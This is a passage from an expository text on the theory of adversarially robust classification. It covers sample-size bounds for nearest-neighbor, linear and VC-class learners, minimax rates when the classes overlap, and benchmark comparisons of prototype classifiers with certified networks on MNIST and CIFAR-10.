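training examples, 1-NN has a robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $r/2$, averaged over random training sets. The brackets mean rounding up. The proof has three steps.

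1. Cut every axis into $\lceil 1/r\rceil$ equal pieces. This divides the cube into $N=\lceil 1/r\rceil^d$ cells with sides of at most $r$. If a test input shares its cell with a training example, that example is at most $r$ away, so it has the same label. By the margin calculation for 1-NN, with $t\le r$, the input withstands perturbations up to $r-t/2\ge r/2$.
2. Let $p_j$ be the probability that an input falls into cell $j$. The probability that a test input falls into this cell and all $n$ training examples miss it is $p_j(1-p_j)^n$, which is at most $p_je^{-np_j}$.
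3. The function $ue^{-u}$ is never larger than $1/e$. With $u=np_j$, each cell therefore contributes at most $1/(en)$, and the total probability of landing in a cell without training examples satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j(1-p_j)^n\ \le\ \frac{N}{en}.$$

For $n=37N$ the right side is $1/(37e)$, or 0.994%. With 36 in place of 37 it would be just over 1%.

At $r=0.25$, each axis is divided into four pieces. In two dimensions, this gives 16 cells and a bound of 592 examples. In ten dimensions, it gives about a million cells and a bound of about 39 million examples. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the bound has 474 digits.

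The theorem holds for every r-separated distribution on the cube, including those that put most inputs in one cell and spread the rest thinly over the others. If the inputs are spread evenly over the cells, the share that lands in an empty cell is about $e^{-n/N}$, and in the two-dimensional case 74 examples are enough instead of 592.

Cells that no input can fall in add nothing to the sum, so $N$ can exclude them. If the data lies on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, $N$ grows roughly as $(1/r)^k$, regardless of the number of features. But $k$ may still be too large in practice. Prach and Lampert estimate a dimension of about 28 from the distances between CIFAR-10 images. At that dimension, halving the distance to the nearest neighbor takes about 270 million times as many images.

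The bound is also larger for Euclidean distance, because the diagonal of a cell is $\sqrt d$ times as long as its side, so the cells must be smaller. At $r=0.25$ in ten dimensions, each axis must be divided into 13 pieces instead of 4, which raises the bound from 39 million examples to about 5 trillion.

Wang and colleagues had already given a finite sample size in 2018 for $k$-NN in regions where labels are certain. They require that, around every point an attacker can reach, the smallest ball containing a fraction $p$ of all inputs has only the right label. For 1-NN in two dimensions with $p=1/16$, their formula requires about 30 million examples for 90% confidence. The guarantee is stronger in that it covers all such inputs at once, but most of the excess comes from a loose step in the proof that replaces $\ln(2n)$ with $n^{1/4}$.

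### What robustness adds to the bound

The same method gives a sample size for ordinary accuracy. 1-NN is right at a test input if some training example lies within $2r$ of it, because every example that close has the right label. To withstand perturbations of size $s$, it needs one within $2(r-s)$. The cells can therefore have sides of length $2r$ in one case and $2(r-s)$ in the other. Ignoring the rounding, the two sufficient sample sizes differ by the factor

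$$\left(\frac{2r}{2(r-s)}\right)^{d}=\left(1-\frac sr\right)^{-d}.$$

At $r=0.25$ in ten dimensions, about 38,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy, compared with the 39 million for 99% robust accuracy at $s=0.125$. The factor depends strongly on how much of the available margin $r$ one wants to use:

| Share of the margin, $s/r$ | $d=2$ | $d=10$ | $d=28$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 19 |
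| 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 | 270 million |
| 0.9 | 100 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{28}$ |

This comparison is between upper bounds, and the true difference may be much smaller on a particular distribution. For example, if each class is a single cluster with a diameter below $r$, one example from each cluster gives 1-NN perfect accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at $r/2$, in any dimension. On the parallel $k$-dimensional sheets of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, robustness multiplies the number of examples by $(1-s/r)^{-k/2}$. For $k=10$ and $s=r/2$, this factor is 32 instead of 1,024.

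### Separated data on which robustness is exponentially harder

Prach and Lampert proved that every method, not just 1-NN, needs exponentially many examples to classify some separated data robustly. In their construction, the first $d-1$ features of an input are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so together they pick one of the $2^{d-1}$ corners of a hypercube. A coin flip fixes each corner's label in advance. The last feature also encodes the label, but on a tiny scale, such as $0.001$ for positive inputs and $-0.001$ for negative ones.

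Two inputs with different labels must be at different corners, so they differ by 2 in at least one feature. The classes are therefore at least 2 apart in both the sup norm and Euclidean distance. A classifier that rounds the first $d-1$ features to the nearest corner and looks up that corner's label withstands every perturbation smaller than 1. The sign of the last feature always gives the correct label, so a learner that knows this rule needs no training examples to classify accurately.

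Now let an attacker set the last feature to zero, which takes a perturbation of only 0.001. The corner is all that remains. If it appeared in the training set, the learner may know its label. If it did not, the training data contains no information about it, and any prediction is right with probability 1/2. A sample of $n$ examples contains at most $n$ corners, so averaged over all ways of labeling them, robust accuracy is at most

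$$\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\Big)\frac12=\frac12+\frac{n}{2^{d}}.$$

With 21 features and 50,000 examples, the formula gives 52.4%. By the same formula, reaching 99% takes at least a million examples. Because random examples often repeat a corner, even the best possible learner needs about 4.1 million of them.

1-NN comes close to this optimum. It withstands all perturbations below 1 at every corner in its training set, and about 4.8 million examples contain 99% of the corners. With sup-norm distance, it also needs a sample of this order to be accurate, because a corner missing from the training set is equally far from all the others. The gap on this data is therefore between different methods. A classifier that relies on the last feature is accurate without any training data but not robust, while a method that ignores that feature needs most of the corners in its training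 set.

Separation alone does not ensure that robust learning needs few examples, even at radii that are a tiny fraction of the gap. Random labels are an extreme case. If the label depended on only three of the features, for example, a learner that looked for such rules would need far fewer examples. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all separated data with fewer than exponentially many examples. Whether real images resemble the construction is an empirical question, though Prach and Lampert found low-variance directions in CIFAR-10 that help ordinary networks but are too weak to help robust ones.

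*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) derives a similar bound for the size of neural networks. A network with on the order of $Nd$ parameters can fit $N$ training examples robustly. A network that is also robust on new inputs may need a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even if a linear classifier separates the classes. For data on a surface of dimension $k$, the number is exponential in $k$. 1-NN needs comparable memory because it has to store all its examples.

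### Linear classifiers

Far fewer examples are enough if the robust classifier has a simple form. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) assume that some linear classifier has 100% robust accuracy at radius $r$. The hypercube data generally violates this assumption because its linear classifier is not robust, and robustness requires a nonlinear one.

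For ordinary accuracy, a standard method is to choose the flat boundary with the widest margin on the training set. With $n$ training samples, its expected error is of order $\rho^2/n$, where $\rho$ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin, both in Euclidean distance. This rate does not depend on the number of features, $d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that robust classification can require more samples by a factor of order $d$. For every learning algorithm and every $n$, there is a distribution with a bounded $\rho$ on which the expected robust loss is at least of order $d/n$, both for attacks in the sup norm and for attacks in Euclidean distance.

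In the difficult distributions, the gap between the classes is just wide enough for robustness at radius $r$, so only one flat boundary is robust. Many boundaries are accurate, and a learner can find one without seeing the inputs closest to the gap. To find the robust one, it must see inputs near the edge of each class, and the number it needs grows with the dimension. The best robust loss and the best ordinary loss are both zero for these distributions, so a difference between them cannot explain why robust learning needs more samples. In the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues, the two losses generally differ.

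The dependence on $d$ disappears if the gap is wider than necessary. Put a ball of radius $r$ around every possible input, and suppose a flat boundary still separates the enlarged classes with a margin of $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then use a variant of the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that goes through the examples one by one and adjusts a weight vector $w$ after each mistake:

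1. Move the training example $x_i$ by up to $r$ in the direction that hurts the current classifier most. In the sup norm, this means changing each feature by $r$, against the sign of its weight if the example is positive and in the direction of that sign if it is negative. Call the result $z$.
2. If the classifier mislabels $z$, replace $w$ by $w+y_iz$.

All points $z$ belong to the enlarged classes. A classical theorem limits the number of updates to order $(\Delta/\gamma)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the enlarged data, regardless of the number of examples or features. Successful attacks therefore become rare as the algorithm sees more examples, and the expected robust loss is of order $(\Delta/\gamma)^2/n$. For $\Delta/\gamma=10$, a sample of order 10,000 reduces this loss to 1%.

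Some slack between the perturbation radius and the gap also helps 1-NN, but its bound still grows exponentially with the dimension. The perceptron avoids this growth because it assumes a flat boundary, while 1-NN allows the labels to change anywhere the classes are far enough apart.

### Robust learning of a fixed class

The usual measure of the size of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, $v=d+1$. If the class contains a perfect classifier, some method that learns from $n$ samples has an expected error of order $v/n$ on every distribution, and no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

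The natural way to make such learning robust is to pick from the class a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set under attack. Adversarial training approximates this method. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that the method can fail at any sample size, even if $v=1$ and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. They also found a more complicated method that always works, but their bound on the number of samples it needs was exponential in $v$.

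In August 2026, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a robust error of order $v/n$ is possible for every class and every kind of perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same bound and published it a month later in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They conclude that "adversarial robustness incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". Their result also covers classes without a perfectly robust classifier, where the robust error exceeds the best in the class by at most order $\sqrt{v/n}$, again as in ordinary learning.

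Both methods train many classifiers on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote. A single classifier may misclassify a point near almost every input, and an attacker only needs to find that point. If the classifiers make their mistakes at different points, most of them are right at each such point, so the majority vote is correct there.

For each subset of the training set, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a classifier that makes no robust mistakes on that subset, and the classifiers then vote. To bound the error of the vote, they take a sample of $m$ examples and leave out one at a time. Let $q$ be the number of examples $i$ for which the vote trained without example $i$ mislabels some point $z_i$ that an attacker can move the example to.

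1. At least half of the subsets without example $i$ produce a classifier that mislabels $z_i$. These are at least a quarter of all subsets. An average subset therefore mislabels at least $q/4$ of the points, and it follows that at least one in 16 subsets mislabels at least $q/5$ of them.
2. On $q$ points, a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of mistakes, if $q\ge v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ mistakes must therefore come from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/v)^v\big)$ subsets.
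3. A subset that contains example $i$ never mislabels $z_i$, because its classifier has no robust mistakes on its own training data. All subsets with this pattern must therefore lack the same $q/5$ or more examples, and there are at most $2^{m-q/5}$ such subsets.

Together, the last two steps give

$$2^{q/5}\le16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v},$$

which is false once $q$ exceeds $60v$. In a random sample each example is equally likely to be the one left out, so after training on $n$ examples the vote has an expected robust error of at most $60v/(n+1)$. For $v=10$, a sample of 60,000 brings this below 1%.

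Training on all $2^n$ subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection is enough. Montasser showed that the number of classifiers needed is on the order of the dual VC dimension, a related measure that can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$ for a class of VC dimension $v$. For some classes, a learner that trains fewer classifiers than this can fail no matter how many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs a vote of only three classifiers, so robust learning can require exponentially more computation even when it requires no additional data.

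### Why the bounds do not contradict each other

The 2026 theorems compare ordinary and robust learning of the same class, each on its own hardest distribution. The earlier results compare them on the same distribution, which may be easy for one and hard for the other. On the difficult distributions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the robust loss is of order $d/n$, which is also the worst-case rate for ordinary learning of linear classifiers. The gap exists because ordinary learning on these distributions is much easier than its worst case. The same is true of the Gaussian example, where ordinary accuracy takes one sample and robustness takes order $\sqrt d$, still fewer than the worst case of order $d$.

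On the hypercube, the two tasks require different classes. A class containing only the sign of the last feature has VC dimension 0, but that classifier is not robust. A class with a robust classifier for every labeling of the $2^{d-1}$ corners must produce all of those labelings, so its VC dimension is at least $2^{d-1}$. For such a class, the 2026 bound is exponential in $d$, which agrees with Prach and Lampert's lower bound.

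A similar calculation applies to 1-NN. Suppose the data is known only to lie in the unit cube and to be r-separated in the sup norm, and the goal is robustness at a radius $s$ below $r$. If the cube is divided into cells with sides of at most $2(r-s)$, no cell touches the perturbation regions of two different classes, because those regions are more than $2(r-s)$ apart. The set of classifiers that give each cell a single label therefore always contains a perfectly robust one, and the VC dimension of this set is the number of cells. Under the 2026 theorems, the required sample is then proportional to the number of cells, as it is in the bound for 1-NN. The theorems give a smaller sample size only when more is known about the labels than that the classes are separated.

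## 2021 to 2026: the cost of attacks when classes touch

On r-separated data, the boundary can run through the gap between the classes, so the best possible robust accuracy is 100%. When the classes touch, an accurate boundary has to run through a region where inputs occur, and an attacker can push nearby inputs across it. Recent statistical work calculates the resulting loss of accuracy. Under a worst-case attack, part of that loss remains no matter how large the sample is.

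### Smoothness, margin and the ordinary rate

These calculations need some limit on how irregular $\eta(x)$, the probability of a positive label, can be. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, combined two conditions that later work on attacks adopted. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly $\eta$ changes, and the margin exponent $\alpha$ limits how many inputs have nearly random labels:

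$$|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|^{\beta}\ \ (\beta\le1),\qquad P\big(|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le Ct^{\alpha}.$$

For $\beta>1$, the smoothness condition limits how quickly the slope of $\eta$ changes. If $C=1$, up to 10% of inputs can have an $\eta$ between 0.49 and 0.51 when $\alpha=0.5$, but only up to 1% can when $\alpha=1$.

Together the conditions determine how quickly accuracy can approach that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Suppose a learner divides the input space into cells with sides of length $h$ and estimates $\eta$ from the labels in each cell. The estimate has an error of order $h^\beta$ because $\eta$ varies within the cell, and another of order $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$ because the cell contains only about $nh^d$ examples. The two are equal at $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, where both have size $\delta=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The learner then mislabels mainly inputs whose $\eta$ is within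 about $\delta$ of 1/2. These make up a share of order $\delta^\alpha$, and each mistake costs at most about $2\delta$ in expected accuracy because the label is almost a coin flip. The total shortfall, called the ordinary excess risk, has order

$$\delta^{1+\alpha}=n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Audibert and Tsybakov proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The running example will use $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=2$, with all constants set to 1. With 10,000 examples, the best cells have sides of 0.1 and hold about 100 examples each, and the ordinary excess risk is about 0.032.

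### Perturbations chosen without looking at the classifier

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied $k$-NN on test inputs moved a distance $r$ in a random direction. In the preprint's appendix, they also analyzed a deliberate attack that moves an input with $\eta>1/2$ to the point within reach where $\eta$ is lowest, and any other input to the point within reach where $\eta$ is highest. This attack uses the true label probabilities but not the training sample or the classifier.

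In both cases, the excess risk has order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}.$$

For $\beta\le1$, the second term arises because moving an input by $r$ changes $\eta$ by at most order $r^\beta$, so the perturbation acts like an additional estimation error of that size. In the running example with $r=0.01$, this term is only 0.001, and more data keep helping until the sample reaches about 100 million. The preprint includes a proof that no method can do better, but the published abstract says only that $k$-NN "heuristically matches" the best possible rate.

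For a smoother $\eta$, Xing and colleagues calculated the constants as well. When the perturbation dominates the excess risk, the deliberate attack adds $2d$ times as much risk as the random one, since a random direction mostly runs parallel to the boundary in high dimensions. Both increases are still of order $r^2$. They also found that adding the same random noise to the training data does not help in the limit if the noise is small.

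A worst-case attacker does far more damage than a perturbation chosen in advance, because it knows both the classifier and the true label. Suppose an input has a 51% chance of a positive label. A perturbation chosen in advance that makes the classifier answer "negative" raises the chance of an error from 49% to 51%. If a worst-case attacker can produce either prediction, it picks the wrong one, and the chance of an error is 100%. Ordinary mistakes near the boundary add little to the error rate when labels are uncertain, but that uncertainty does not protect against this attacker.

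### Splitting the loss into mistakes and exposure

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked out the best possible rate under worst-case attacks. They measure the excess risk under attack, $\mathcal E_r(f)$, as the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier minus the robust accuracy of $f$. At $r=0$ this is the ordinary excess risk $\mathcal E_0(f)$. They also define $B_r(f)$ as the probability that $f$ gives both labels somewhere within $r$ of a random input, or roughly that the input lies within $r$ of the decision boundary. For every classifier and every distribution,

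$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big)\ \le\ \mathcal E_r(f)\ \le\ \mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

The proof considers one input $x$ at a time. Let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-\frac12|$, so the Bayes-optimal classifier errs at $x$ with probability $\frac12-\Delta$.

1. If $f$ gives only one label within $r$ of $x$, the attacker can do nothing. The excess risk at $x$ is 0 if $f$ agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier and $2\Delta$ if it does not, exactly as without an attack.
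2. If $f$ gives both labels within $r$ of $x$, the attacker always succeeds. The excess risk at $x$ is $1-(\frac12-\Delta)=\frac12+\Delta$. Here $x$ adds 1 to $B_r$ and either 0 or $2\Delta$ to $\mathcal E_0$. The sum is at least 1 and at most $1+2\Delta$, so $\frac12+\Delta$ lies between half the sum and the whole sum.

Averaging over all inputs gives the inequality. In the earlier example with a narrow strip of mostly negative labels, attacks lowered the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy from 87% to 63%, so $\mathcal E_r$ is 24%. The classifier makes no avoidable mistakes, and 30% of the inputs lie within $r$ of its boundaries, so the inequality requires $\mathcal E_r$ to be between 15% and 30%.

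### The part that more data cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur throughout the cube $[0,1]^d$, with a density that stays between two positive constants. Attacks use Euclidean distance and cannot leave the cube. If $\eta$ is equally smooth in every direction, the smallest excess risk that any method can guarantee for all such distributions has order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\psi(r),\qquad
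\psi(r)=\begin{cases}r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if }\alpha\beta<1,\\ r\log(e/r) & \text{if }\alpha\beta=1\text{ and }\beta>1,\\ r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the ordinary rate. The attack term $\psi(r)$ does not depend on $n$. In the running example with $r=0.01$, it is $0.01^{0.75}\approx0.032$, over thirty times the effect of a perturbation chosen without looking at the classifier.

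| Training examples | Statistical term | Attack term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.209 |
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

The terms are equal at 10,000 examples. Using 100 times as much data reduces the statistical term by 82% but the sum by only 41%, and no amount of data brings the sum below 0.032. The actual values depend on constants that the theory does not specify.

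The attack term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. In the worst case, it is the difference between the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier and the robust accuracy of the r-optimal one. The difference is much smaller for some distributions in the class, and it is zero if the same label is more likely at every point.

For r-separated classes, this difference is zero, because $\mathcal E_0$ and $B_r$ both vanish when the boundary lies in the middle of the gap. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because its assumptions exclude separated classes. It assumes that inputs fill the cube, leaving no gap, and that $\eta$ is continuous, so $\eta$ must pass through 1/2 between a mostly positive region and a mostly negative one.

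Separation also speeds up ordinary learning. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, an earlier version of the 2007 work, shows that the ordinary excess risk can fall exponentially with $n$ if $\eta$ stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

### Erase or retain

To show that the attack term is unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues construct distributions in which $\eta$ repeatedly crosses 1/2 along one coordinate. Take an interval of length about $h$ in which $\eta$ rises above 1/2 by about $h^\beta$ in one part and falls below it by as much in another. A classifier has two options:

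- It can erase the change by giving the whole interval one label. It is then wrong on a stretch of length about $h$, at a cost of about $h^\beta$ per unit of length, for a total of order $h^{\beta+1}$.
- It can retain the change by using both labels. The interval then contains a boundary, and the attacker wins on a stretch of length about $r$.

The interval therefore costs at least the smaller of $h^{\beta+1}$ and $r$, up to a constant. The two are equal at $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$.

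The total cost depends on how many such intervals the margin condition allows. If there are $M$ of them, about $Mh$ of the inputs have an $\eta$ within $h^\beta$ of 1/2. The margin condition limits this share to order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, so $M$ can be as large as $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$. Multiplying $M$ by the cost $r$ of each interval gives the fractional power in $\psi$. In the running example, $h$ is 0.1 and about three intervals fit, each with a cost of about 0.01, so the total cost is about 0.03.

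When $\alpha\beta>1$, the margin condition keeps the number of crossings from growing at small scales. A single boundary then gives the worst case, with a cost proportional to $r$. In the critical case $\alpha\beta=1$ with $\beta>1$, $\eta$ can oscillate ever faster toward one point, with one crossing at each of the scales 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. About $\log(1/r)$ of these scales are large enough to add $r$ each to the cost, for a total of about $r\log(1/r)$.

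The theorem also covers data that is smoother in some directions than in others, as real data may be. The attack term depends only on the smoothness in the roughest direction, while the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean over all directions. If the second coordinate in the running example has smoothness 3 instead of 1, the statistical term improves from $n^{-0.375}$ to $n^{-0.45}$. The attack term stays at 0.032, and the statistical term falls to that level at about 2,150 examples instead of 10,000.

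### Why attacks call for larger cells

The method that reaches the optimal rate divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each and predicts "positive" where the polynomial is at least 1/2. With equal smoothness in all directions, the cells should have sides of order

$$h=\max\big(n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\ r^{1/(\beta+1)}\big).$$

Under a strong attack, the cells stop shrinking as the sample grows. In the running example, the ordinary rule gives cells of side 0.032 for a sample of one million, but at $r=0.01$ the rule above keeps them at 0.1.

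A classifier with small cells can follow every small change in $\eta$, but each change it follows adds a boundary that an attacker can use. For $\alpha\beta<1$, the exposure $B_r$ has order $rh^{\alpha\beta-1}$, which grows as $h$ shrinks, while the ordinary smoothing error, $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, falls. At $h=0.1$, both are 0.032. At $h=0.01$, the smoothing error is 0.001 and the exposure is 0.1.

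Regression needs less smoothing than classification, because a small change in the input changes a smooth prediction only slightly but can reverse a class label. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found that the best excess risk also splits into a statistical term and an attack term. But for regression the bandwidth only has to be of order $r$, or 0.01 in the example.

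This method suits data that fills the cube. If a cell contains too few examples for a reliable fit, the estimate defaults to 1/2 and the prediction to "positive". On separated classes, it would therefore label small cells in the gap arbitrarily, which is also why histograms fail there.

### The price of ordinary accuracy

Since smaller cells improve accuracy but increase exposure, a learner may have to give up one for the other. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best excess risk under attack when the ordinary excess risk must not exceed a budget $\varepsilon$. Their result covers $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, and requires enough data to meet the budget. The attack term is then of order

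$$\begin{cases}r^{\alpha\beta} & \text{if }\varepsilon\le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\ r\,\varepsilon^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))} & \text{if } r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}<\varepsilon\le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},\\ r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{for larger }\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

For the running example with $r=0.01$, this gives:

| Budget for ordinary excess risk | Examples needed to meet it | Attack term |
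|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 10,000 | 0.032 |
| 0.008 | 390,000 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 100 million | 0.100 |

A learner that uses a larger sample only to improve ordinary accuracy can therefore become less robust. Loosening the budget beyond 0.032 brings no further gain, and tightening it below 0.001 does no further harm.

The conflict can be mild. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, with $d=1$ and $r=n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the excess risk under attack by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 for a million examples. Both risks still go to zero. The theorem establishes a trade-off for touching classes, but it doesn't settle the dispute over images, where the classes may be separated.

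### Choosing the cell size from data

The optimal cell size depends on the smoothness of $\eta$, which is unknown in practice, so Zhang and colleagues propose a classifier called ALPHA that chooses the size by validation. ALPHA sets aside about $n/\log n$ examples, or 1,086 out of 10,000, and trains one classifier on the rest for each combination of side lengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to the attack radius. It keeps the classifier with the lowest robust error on the held-out examples. It repeats this for several random splits and takes a majority vote. ALPHA reaches the optimal rate without requiring $\alpha$ or $\beta$ as inputs if $\alpha\bar\beta<d$, where $\bar\beta$ is the harmonic mean smoothness, but it must be given $r$.

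In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the cells by robust error instead of ordinary error greatly reduced exposure at larger radii and only modestly increased ordinary excess risk. Another simulation, with 3,000 examples, showed the predicted trade-off. As the allowed ordinary excess risk grew, the excess risk under attack stayed level, then fell, then leveled off.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ALPHA with four other defenses on 569 breast tumors, using three measurements to predict whether each was malignant. They converted the measurements to ranks between 0 and 1, trained every method for a radius of 0.08 and tested at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. PGD-AT and TRADES are forms of adversarial training for neural networks. The errors are averages over all radii and 100 random splits:

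| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| PGD-AT | 6.79% |
| TRADES | 7.01% |
| $k$-NN after adversarial pruning | 8.92% |
| 1-NN with the 2018 defense | 9.61% |

ALPHA misclassified about half a tumor fewer than PGD-AT per test set of 114. The two nearest-neighbor defenses did worse at every radius. Forcing a gap between the classes may not suit data whose classes overlap. The comparison tested all methods against the same pool of attacks, so the true worst-case errors may be higher. Ranking spreads each of the three measurements evenly along its own axis, but it doesn't make them fill the cube together, so these data may not satisfy the assumptions behind ALPHA's guarantee.

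## Nearest neighbors and neural networks compared in practice, 2018 to 2026

On the breast tumor data, adversarially trained networks had error rates about two to three percentage points lower than the nearest-neighbor defenses. Those data have only three features, and nearest neighbors may need far more examples for images, which have hundreds or thousands. Neighbor-based classifiers can still rival some certified networks on MNIST, but networks are far ahead on CIFAR-10 in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Even the best networks fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, although the measured distances between classes would allow a perfect score at that attack radius.

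### Prototypes in place of stored images

The training images alone fix the boundary of 1-NN, so it has no trainable part. A nearest-prototype classifier applies the same rule to a smaller set of artificial examples (prototypes), which training moves to where they classify best. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann gave such classifiers a robustness guarantee in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020), using a standard training method, generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). If the nearest prototype of the right class lies at distance $t$ from an input and the nearest one of any other class at distance $D$, no perturbation shorter than $(D-t)/2$ changes the prediction. This is the margin calculation for 1-NN, with $D$ in place of $2r$.

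The guarantee is quick to compute but often far too cautious. With Euclidean distance, one can compute how far the input is from the plane midway between two prototypes, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did for 1-NN. If $D=10$, $t=8$ and the prototypes are 6 apart, the simple guarantee is 1, but the plane is 3 away. For a GLVQ classifier on MNIST, the simple guarantee certified a robust accuracy of 34.4% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the same classifier's exact robust accuracy, which was 67.1%.

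They also trained their own prototypes, which they call PNPC, to maximize a tighter lower bound on the robustness radius of each training image. A cap on this bound keeps training from giving a few easy images very large margins at the expense of the others. The MNIST version has 4,000 prototypes, 400 per digit, compared with 60,000 training images for 1-NN. Training takes a few hours on a laptop.

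### MNIST

Voráček and Hein compared these classifiers with five networks that come with deterministic robustness certificates. All results are for Euclidean attacks with a radius of 1.58:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| GLVQ prototypes | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| PNPC prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| GloRob network | 97.0% | 62.8% to 81.9% |
| OrthConv network | 98.1% | 61.0% to 75.5% |
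| LocLip network | 96.3% | 55.8% to 78.2% |
| BCP network | 92.4% | 47.9% to 64.7% |
| CAP network | 88.1% | 44.5% to 67.9% |

The values for 1-NN and the prototypes are exact. For the networks, the lower number is the certified robust accuracy, and the higher one is the share of test images on which an attack failed. 1-NN, at 47.3%, is less robust than four of the five networks, whose certified values are all higher. PNPC, at 73.0%, is more robust than the BCP and CAP networks, but it may or may not be more robust than the other three, whose ranges include 73.0%. PNPC has the highest certified robust accuracy in the table, though part of its lead may come from having an exact certificate.

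Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, can do better than PNPC at some radii, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. At a radius of 1.5, the best smoothed network had a certified robust accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 75.5% for PNPC. At a radius of 2, the same network's certified accuracy was 0%, compared with 56.1% for PNPC.

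For sup-norm attacks on MNIST, one can combine these results with those of Yang and colleagues, who attacked ordinary and robustly trained networks at the same radius of 0.1. TRADES, one of the training methods they used, penalizes a network when its output changes within the perturbation radius.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, voting by Euclidean distance | 96.9% | at least 78.3% |
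| PNPC, voting by Euclidean distance | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Small network, ordinary training | 99.2% | at most 47.3% |
| Larger network, ordinary training | 99.5% | at most 81.4% |
| Larger network, TRADES | 99.6% | at most 98.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, a certified network | 98.2% | at least 93.0% |

The value for CROWN-IBP is its certified robust accuracy at the larger radius of 0.3, which is also a lower bound at 0.1.

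With ordinary training, the small network is more accurate than 1-NN but at least 31 points less robust. Training the network for robustness makes it the more robust of the two. CROWN-IBP beats PNPC by at least 7 points, and its lead grows at larger radii, even if the prototype classifier uses sup-norm distance to match the attack. At radius 0.3, robust accuracy is about 81% for GLVQ with sup-norm distance, about 79% for PNPC, and at least 93.0% for CROWN-IBP.

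### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the networks win clearly. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the results are:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| GLVQ prototypes | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| PNPC prototypes | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| LocLip network | 77.4% | 60.7% to 70.4% |
| Prach and Lampert's network | 76.8% | at least 61.7% |

The first four rows are from Voráček and Hein. Prach and Lampert also cite a network from 2024 with a certified robust accuracy of 78.1% at this radius.

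The main problem with 1-NN here is low accuracy rather than fragility. It mislabels nearly two thirds of the images before any attack. Attacks overturn only about one in six of its correct predictions, while the LocLip certificate fails for more than one in five of the LocLip network's correct predictions. Moving the prototypes helps by about 13 points, but pixel distance is still a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

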